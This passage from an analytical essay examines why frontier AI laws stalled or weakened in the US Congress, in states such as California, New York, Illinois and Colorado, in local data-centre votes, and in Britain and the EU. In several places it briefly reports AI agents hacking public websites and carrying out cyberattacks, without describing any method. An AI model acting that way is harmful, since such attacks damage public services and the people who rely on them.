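In return, the bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. A document from Trahan's office listed frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards.

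The strongest public opposition came from people who wanted more regulation. Brad Carson, head of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the bill's attention to loss of control but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. Advocates could reasonably prefer the state laws they already had to a federal bill that might get weaker as it moved through Congress. But this also means that safety groups, as well as AI companies, can stop a federal safety bill.

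### September 2026

Congress was closer to acting in September than it had ever been. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that Jacob Coxon's resignation mainly prompted talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. People familiar with the talks thought the three might introduce a bill the following week, and saw it as the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterm elections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

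The talks soon ran into disputes over how far the bill should go, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. By September 29 the talks had stalled, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up the bill until the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

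Several other proposals were available. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describe most of them:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Stage by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control | Introduced in 2025; no floor vote |
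| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), House | Require public safety frameworks and override some state laws for three years | Draft released in June; no floor vote |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R), House | Require a "kill switch" and let Homeland Security order shutdowns | No floor vote |
| Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D), Senate | Create a duty of care, with power to block unsafe models | Still under negotiation |
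| Sanders (I), Senate | Ban superintelligence | Announced; no timetable for a vote |
| Kennedy (R), Senate | Require a kill switch | Announced; no timetable for a vote |
| Warner (D) and Schatz (D), Senate | Create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards | Cruz objected on September 29 |

Congress already had several proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced theirs a year earlier. They asked congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents hacked into public websites, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and proposals were ready, but the politics stream was missing. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that it would not act first. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards,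 according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

Leaders gave several reasons for waiting. Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. Hardly any of the bills proposed a moratorium, so the argument about China was a poor one against most of them. Thune was unsure whether his own bill would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, mentioned the short time left and other priorities. Senator Rick Scott asked why anyone expected Congress to manage AI when it hadn't passed a budget.

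Trump's opposition was probably more important than any of these. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. His posts also made it riskier for Republicans who face primary voters to support such a bill. Tillis, who was retiring and would not face another primary, contradicted him about the "hoax".

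On September 29, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have required developers to give a new safety board access to a model at least 45 days before release. It would also have required them to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Warner told the Senate that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act.

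Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that a federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily. That warning was fair, since the bill was so new that it had no number yet, though the year-old Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not had a vote either. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the election.

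One objection was enough to stop Warner's bill that day. Even without the objection, the bill would have had to pass the House, which had gone home, and get Trump's signature. Cruz and Klobuchar had used the same procedure to pass the Take It Down Act, so they could work together when they agreed on a remedy.

The two sides' public positions leave little room for a deal on frontier AI. Cruz wants federal rules that override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposes overriding them if the federal standard is too weak. Only a strong federal standard that overrides state laws might satisfy both. The bill that Reuters described was roughly of that kind, but the negotiators couldn't agree on how strong the standard should be.

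Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. Suppose a Democratic senator values having no law at 0, the compromise available now at 50, and the bill a Democratic Congress would write at 80. If the better bill has a 70 percent chance of becoming law next year, waiting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, so the senator waits even though they want a law. If the risk of a Trump veto cuts the chance to 50 percent, waiting is worth only 40 and the senator should take the deal. NPR judged that Democrats seemed ready to wait.

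The outcome in September can't be explained by united industry opposition, because OpenAI had asked for mandatory national requirements, and leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had supported independent assessment. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves. But even if the companies' requests were insincere, they gave Republicans political cover to vote for a binding law, and that cover was not enough.

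The view that majorities win when voters care and institutions allow it explains this record better. Voters had come to care more about AI, but still far less than about the cost of living. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, which voters notice on their bills. The September warnings were alarming, but nobody had died, and Solender points out that Congress's recent bipartisan laws mostly followed crises, such as the pandemic. Warner likewise said that Congress never acts without a "holy heck moment".

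### Executive action in place of a law

The White House did more about frontier AI in 2026 than Congress did, although Trump opposed regulation in public. At the start of June he signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Later that month the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, then lifted them on June 30. The controls were among the strictest steps any American government had taken against particular AI models, and Congress did not vote on imposing or lifting them.

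The voluntary reviews were also hard for outsiders to judge. In August the White House gave some companies an outline of how the reviews would work but did not publish the details. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen AI safety advocates asked for the details and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and the text the White House released makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lists steps to take. When asked, Trump said people should trust the executives to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people."

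The commitments later got deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

If the thermostat model applies to AI, a prominent agreement like the Accord could reduce demand for a law. There is no sign of that yet. Navigator found more support for regulation in October, after the signing, than in the previous December. This is a weak test, because many respondents may never have heard of the Accord.

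The Accord seems to have had more effect on Congress. When reporters asked Johnson about legislation on the day of the signing, he praised the industry's principles and did not commit to any bill. A legislator who wants to avoid a difficult vote can now say the companies are already dealing with the problem.

The Accord could still help a later law. It says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and Tillis had similarly suggested that industry start the rules and Congress write some of them into law. Once six companies have paid for auditors, a law requiring auditors would cost them little, and they might welcome having it apply to their competitors. But companies also made voluntary promises to Biden in 2023, and no federal law followed. Until Congress acts, a company can abandon its commitments, and a president can drop the arrangement as easily as Trump revoked Biden's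 order.

### Plans for the next Congress

Bills that Congress does not pass die when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. That left a few weeks for the lame-duck session, when Cruz hoped his committee might take up the bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar. Schatz also wanted the Senate to deal with AI then. By early December, the Senate had not passed an AI safety law.

House Democrats have a different plan. Several senior members told Courier Newsroom a year earlier that if they won the House, they would make a national AI standard a first-year priority. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu want a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. That power could matter a good deal, because outsiders rarely see what AI companies know about their own models. But Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may not want to give up any authority.

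Democrats will hold both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The administration has its voluntary Accord and still wants to override the states. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht argues that the best time to pass an AI law is right after the midterms, before the next primaries make compromise harder. If so, the opportunity may last only until the second half of 2027.

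The change of control will make the reasons for failure easier to tell apart. Until now, Johnson and Thune could keep a bill from reaching the floor, so nobody knows how many members would have voted for one. If Democratic leaders also fail to schedule a vote on mandatory testing, lobbying or low salience will look like better explanations than Republican leadership. If a bill passes the House and gets between 51 and 59 votes in the Senate, the filibuster will have stopped it, as it stopped background checks in 2013. If a bill passes both chambers and Trump's veto stops it, the reason will be his opposition rather than a lack of majority support in Congress.

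A signed law would be harder to interpret. It would be good evidence that public concern had mattered if it required independent tests and set real penalties despite the main developers' attempts to remove both. If it only wrote the Accord's commitments into law and overrode stricter state rules, the companies would have got most of what they wanted.

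## Why some US states acted before Congress

By late October 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had laws on frontier AI. All three require the largest developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had required neither. Voters in these states don't seem to want regulation much more than other Americans do, so differences in public opinion probably don't explain why these states acted first.

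### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills. The first, SB 1047, covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It required developers to adopt a safety plan before training such a model, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Wiener softened the bill before the final votes. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

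The AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, found in late August 2024 that 70 percent of California voters were in favour and 13 percent against. Earlier that month, a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. In its question, the Chamber warned that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, though the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and few small start-ups spend that much. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by about three to one.

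Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* puts more weight on "ferocious pushback by industry", involving 165 companies and organisations.

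Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee show how far the duties had shrunk:

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in earlier drafts | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt before training; publish a redacted copy | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
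| Shutdown | Be able to shut down models it controls | Disclose whether it can | No duty to be able to |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban | No such ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
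| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, more for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, doesn't explain why he accepted SB 53, which has the same limit and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53's duties were lighter than SB 1047's, and companies were less hostile to it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

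The most telling loss is the audit clause, which legislators removed shortly before the final votes. The committee's analysis says the clause carried out a recommendation to use third-party assessments, which came from a group of experts Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described what was left as more "trust" than "verify", since catching a company that broke its promises would depend largely on an insider speaking up. It added that published plans might help people who later sue a developer, by showing what the industry considers reasonable care.

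### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. New York governors can take months to decide on a bill, and may sign it if legislators promise to pass specified changes afterwards, called chapter amendments. Hochul has used these amendments on about one in seven bills, more than any governor before her, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*.

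City & State (2025) reports that Governor Hochul's opening offer replaced the whole act with text almost identical to SB 53. In her approval message, she wrote that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). Legislators won back some of the provisions they had passed, and she signed the amended version in March 2026.

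| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 1047 had a similar ban on release, but neither state's final law includes one. New York's final law also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It does charge large developers fees to pay for oversight.

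If organised interests decide what becomes law, bills should weaken in clauses that few voters follow, and both of these bills did. According to City & State, powerful AI developers caused the changes to SB 53. But a governor may also want a bill that companies can comply with in several states at once, as they could with Hochul's text. Without records of the negotiations, it's hard to tell how much of the change came from lobbying and how much from her own judgment.

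### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which copies most of the California and New York laws but also makes developers pay an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

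The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer that promised very little could therefore pass easily, though the public could read what it had promised.

Illinois's AI regulation bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent, which cites NBC News. Democrats held 78 House seats, so at least 32 Republicans must have voted yes. Governor JB Pritzker said he was acting because Congress and the president would not, and he called many of them "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

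Special interests were active in Illinois too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce technology lobby, but Anthropic and OpenAI weren't part of it. Lehane lists SB 315 among the laws OpenAI supported. He hopes similar state laws will become a national baseline for Congress to copy, which he calls "reverse federalism". The audit requirement thus passed when two of the companies it would bind accepted it, and industry groups could not stop it alone.

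In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California AI bills, according to CIO Dive: SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI had endorsed both.

In Massachusetts, a stronger proposal has stalled. The state Senate voted in July to have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, which goes beyond auditing paperwork. OpenAI supports independent audits in the state but warned in August that the state's plans could cause confusion. The testing clause is part of an economic development bill, and the House version has nothing on frontier AI. Six legislators have been negotiating over the two versions since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Democrats control both chambers and the governorship, but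 the bill will die if the negotiators don't agree by January 5, 2027.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, before any state had a law on frontier models. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. It required companies to take care to prevent these systems from discriminating, and to write impact assessments describing the harm a system might do.

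The Colorado AI Act was due to start in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to June 30, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining provisions mostly cover transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence an important decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law should start on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

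The bill replacing Colorado's 2024 AI law had support from both parties and from the state Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," he said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Goodwin attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws.

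A long gap between a law's signing and its start date favours companies. Voters who wanted the law can reasonably think they have won and stop paying attention, while the businesses that must comply have more reason to lobby as the deadline approaches. The gap can also mislead researchers who study whether laws match public opinion. Anyone who counted AI laws in 2025 would have listed Colorado as a state that regulated high-risk AI, even though no company ever had to meet the duties in its law.

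### Local limits on data centres

Limits on data centres spread much faster than any of these laws. By early November 2026, a University of Virginia research group had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states, according to *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026). Local governments adopted 196 of these from June to August, more than in the first five months of the year. The group found only 28 adopted in September.

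Most pauses on data centres began with a vote of a city council or county board. They usually last one year, to give officials time to write rules on zoning, water and energy. Several places in California, including Indio and Imperial County, passed 45-day emergency pauses and later extended them. Conservative areas have also acted. By July, nearly a third of Indiana's counties had moved to restrict data centres, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers* (2026).

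Voters also decided directly. On November 3 they favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*:

| What the measures did | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | All passed |
| Ban some, such as large ones | 12 | All passed |
| Pause building for six months | 3 | All passed |
| Add zoning rules, public votes or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
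| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Both passed |
| Allow or support data centres | 13 | All failed |
| Require a review of some developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Eleven of the 17 bans were in Ohio. Hunter reports 47 measures on the same day, but Bonatesta counts six earlier in the year, so 47 is probably the total for 2026. One of the earlier votes was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66 percent voted to require the city to get voter approval for large tax-funded development districts. Three more local votes were due in December.

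These results are the reverse of what happened in Maine, where background checks did far worse on the ballot than in polls. In March 2026 Gallup found that 71 percent of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed one. The 13 measures in favour of data centres won an average of 20 percent of the vote. Campaigners tend to force votes where opposition is already strong, so a national ballot would probably be closer. Still, there is no sign that polls overstated the opposition. None of these votes were about whether companies should test their models, so they can't show how a ballot on frontier AI would go.

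States have been slower than towns to restrict data centres. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centres using 20 megawatts or more, but no state ban was in effect by July 1, 2026. On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered what her office called the first statewide moratorium. It pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres above 50 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 40,000 American homes. New York's legislature had passed its own one-year pause in June. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that her office thought an order would be quicker than negotiating over the bill.

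### Why a local cost becomes a rule sooner

Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake have an advantage in politics. That advantage usually goes to companies, but with data centres it can go to the neighbours. Suppose a planned data centre would cost each of 4,000 nearby households $300 a year in higher bills and lower property values. Together they would lose $1.2 million a year, and they live close enough to attend the same council meeting. The benefits of the extra computing go mostly to people elsewhere who will never hear of the meeting.

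The council also has an easier job than a legislature writing rules for frontier AI. It already has power over land use, it can pause permits without defining a "catastrophic risk", and it needs only four votes from its seven members. The pause expires, so a mistake would be temporary. Federal law is also less of an obstacle. On December 3 President Trump signed an act to speed up federal permits for building, but Hunter points out that data centres typically don't need a federal permit.

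A developer can build in another county, so it has less reason to fight to the end over any single site. For the same reason, hundreds of local victories may do little to slow AI. A rule on testing models, by contrast, would apply to a company wherever it built.

But visible harm can't be the whole explanation. Hunter lists towns in Wisconsin, Oklahoma, Utah and elsewhere that acted with no project pending. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas, although more of the new facilities were planned for rural ones. Some councils seem to have responded to news from other towns, and some rural counties may want the tax revenue. The sharp rise in bans over one summer also suggests that places copied one another.

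### What best explains the state laws

Differences in public opinion between states explain little about which ones acted. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart in their support for mandatory standards. If party were all that mattered, support in a state with 60 Democrats for every 40 Republicans would be one point higher than in a state with the proportions reversed. The wider party gap in the USC survey would make the difference about four points. States differ in other ways too, but a difference of one to four points can't plausibly explain why Illinois acted and Indiana didn't.

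So little variation also makes responsiveness almost impossible to measure. Suppose support across the 50 states has a standard deviation of two points and three states have a law. An estimate of how much each extra point of support raises the chance of a law would have a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points either way. Even if the true effect were as large as three percentage points, a researcher could easily find no statistically significant effect. With a standard deviation of ten points, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 percentage points.

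Public opinion may still explain what the states have in common. It helps account for the 110 to 0 vote and for why Newsom and Hochul each signed a weaker law rather than none. It could also explain the timing, if concern rose everywhere at once.

Party control better matches which states acted. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in 16 states in early 2026, and all three frontier laws came from those 16. If the three laws had been distributed among the states at random, the chance of that would be about 3 percent. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. A 2024 article on state AI bills by Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues also found that Democratic and more liberal legislators were more likely to vote for consumer protections on AI. But 13 of the 16 states had no frontier law, and Colorado's Democrats replaced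 their own AI act.

Fewer veto points probably helped these bills pass, since none of the three states has a 60-vote rule like the US Senate's. The remaining veto points then shaped what the laws required. Democratic legislatures passed both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, but California's Democratic governor vetoed the first and New York's Democratic governor rewrote the second. A six-member committee can still block the Massachusetts clause.

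Having AI companies in a state could make it more or less likely to regulate them, because it has both more reason to act and more to lose. Newsom mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Illinois, where none of the largest frontier developers has its headquarters, passed the strictest of the three laws. But it also acted last, after models had improved and OpenAI had become more open to regulation, so location may not have affected how strict its law was.

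The influence of individual sponsors is the hardest to assess. Wiener introduced a second bill after his first failed, and New York's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, kept a 72-hour reporting rule that Hochul's draft would have weakened. Without persistent sponsors, Illinois might have had no text to copy. But every law has a sponsor, so a fair test would have to include equally determined legislators whose bills died.

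The November elections will allow a better test of whether party control matters more than public opinion. Democrats won both legislative chambers in Wisconsin and Arizona, among other gains. If party control matters more, frontier AI bills should become more likely to pass in states where one party newly holds the legislature and the governorship, even if residents' views on AI hardly change.

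## Public demand and delayed AI laws in Britain and the European Union

If American institutions were the main reason for the gap between public opinion and AI law, the gap should be much smaller in Britain, which has no filibuster or presidential veto. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, a majority large enough to pass almost any bill the government cares about. The unelected House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year, and by convention it doesn't vote down bills promised in the winning party's manifesto.

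Labour's manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). By early December 2026, almost two and a half years after the election, the government had not introduced a bill to impose this regulation.

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules on frontier AI in its manifesto and then won a landslide, so the policy was clearly inside the Overton window. The delay that followed is harder to reconcile with the view that law follows acceptance than anything in the American record.

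### What British polls asked

Imogen Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI rules and has run the main British surveys on them. For the first of two recent ones, the research organisation NatCen used a panel recruited by random sampling, as it explains in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* In November 2024, 72 percent of 3,513 UK residents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Feeling more comfortable with a law is a weaker thing than demanding one, though. The second poll, in late 2025, put questions about regulation itself to 1,928 UK adults:

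| What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether companies should hold back AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down" | 89% agree |
| How important independent regulation of AI is | 89% important, 1% not at all important |
| Whether safety testing should be mandatory | 82% in favour |
| Whether government or regulators should be able to remove harmful tools from public access | 85% in favour |
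| Whether keeping up with other countries on AI is important, even if this means lighter rules | 38% agree |

As in the American polls, some people may have agreed out of habit. But on the last question, agreeing meant wanting lighter rules, and only 38 percent agreed, so habit alone doesn't explain the majority for regulation.

Like most of the American polls, this one didn't measure how much the issue mattered to respondents. It also covered AI products in general, while Labour's promise applied to only a handful of developers.

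British ministers seem to have understood what the public wanted. According to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in December 2026 that the government understood the demand for clear action on AI safety, but he still rejected a new law.

### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

Growth policy is part of the reason for the delay. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, adopted a plan to spread AI through the economy and said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". That December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". Growth policy doesn't fully explain the delay, since Labour had promised a small bill about a few companies and could have passed it without regulating anyone else.

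Growth can also be an argument for regulation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs with a Labour majority, estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but only if people trust it enough to use it. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's protections. For example, no law lets the government inspect a frontier model, requires developers to report serious incidents, or allows anyone to stop a release.

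Relations with the United States probably matter more. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. By late 2026 ministers were openly making a related argument. Reynolds told the BBC on December 6 that Britain could lose access to the best models if it legally required independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that if the government set up a regulator, its AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models, which the companies voluntarily let it test before release.

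The two fears differ because a company would lose far more by leaving the British market than by shutting out the institute. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year in Britain, and a testing law would cost it $20 million in fees and $50 million in delayed sales. It would comply, since leaving would cost more than eight times as much. Refusing the institute early access to a model would lose it no sales, so that threat is more believable, and it is also the one that would hurt the government's own experts.

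Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, opposes new powers and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law when these delays occurred. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, that would be four more delayed or withheld releases in every hundred. These figures don't show how long the delays were or which models they affected, but they don't suggest that a law would cut Britain off from new models.

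The committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on American companies. It argued that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, so Parliament should make access a legal power. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, describes weeks of recent talks with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute.

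Kanishka Narayan has also suggested that Britain hardly needs a new law. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* his claim that Britain has in effect banned superintelligence already, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Narayan didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer who advises on AI told Breese that this overstated the law, since a developer that copies material without permission mostly risks being sued by the copyright owners. A British rule about training also does little about models that companies train in California and sell in Britain.

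Low salience would explain why the government could wait so long with little political damage. The timing fits, since the government took most of its steps after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and a run of cyberattacks by AI agents had put frontier AI in the news. On October 12 Narayan announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as energy, health and water. But the attacks also gave ministers a security reason to act, whatever voters thought.

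The amendment could become Britain's first real power over frontier developers. If an energy company relied on a model, Smith explains, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, inspect it, require it to test the model and penalise it for refusing. Further regulations and an industry consultation have to come first, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the measure was still a bill on November 28, when Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) appeared.

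This is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's argument. If a legal duty to test would drive the companies away, a power to impose one should worry them too. Ministers may think the companies will tolerate a power that covers only essential services, or may not expect to use it much.

The government plans to seek common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before it introduces a broader, dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union had already set terms for AI sold in its own market.

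### How the EU passed the AI Act

An EU law has to go through more institutions than a British one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose it. Both the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must then approve it. In the Council, most laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

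The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Officials worried about discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products, but few voters were asking for a law on AI. The first draft banned a few uses of AI and set requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, for "high-risk" uses like screening job applicants.

After ChatGPT's release, legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. They had their own start-ups to protect, and the French company Mistral had lobbied hard. Negotiators kept the binding rules in December but applied the strictest ones only to the most powerful models. Parliament approved the act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and it came into force that August.

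The EU's binding rules on frontier AI have applied since August 2025. The Commission calls the act the "first-ever legal framework on AI" on its *AI Act* page. Public demand can't have started the act, though it may have helped the rules on models survive. Neither point fits well with a theory in which voters worry first and legislators follow.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to loosen several digital laws, including those on privacy and cookies. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission presented it as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Parliament approved the AI part in mid-June 2026 and the Council followed by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The AI part took effect on July 27, six days before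 most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 | No change |
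| Ban on AI "nudification" apps | None | December 2, 2026 |

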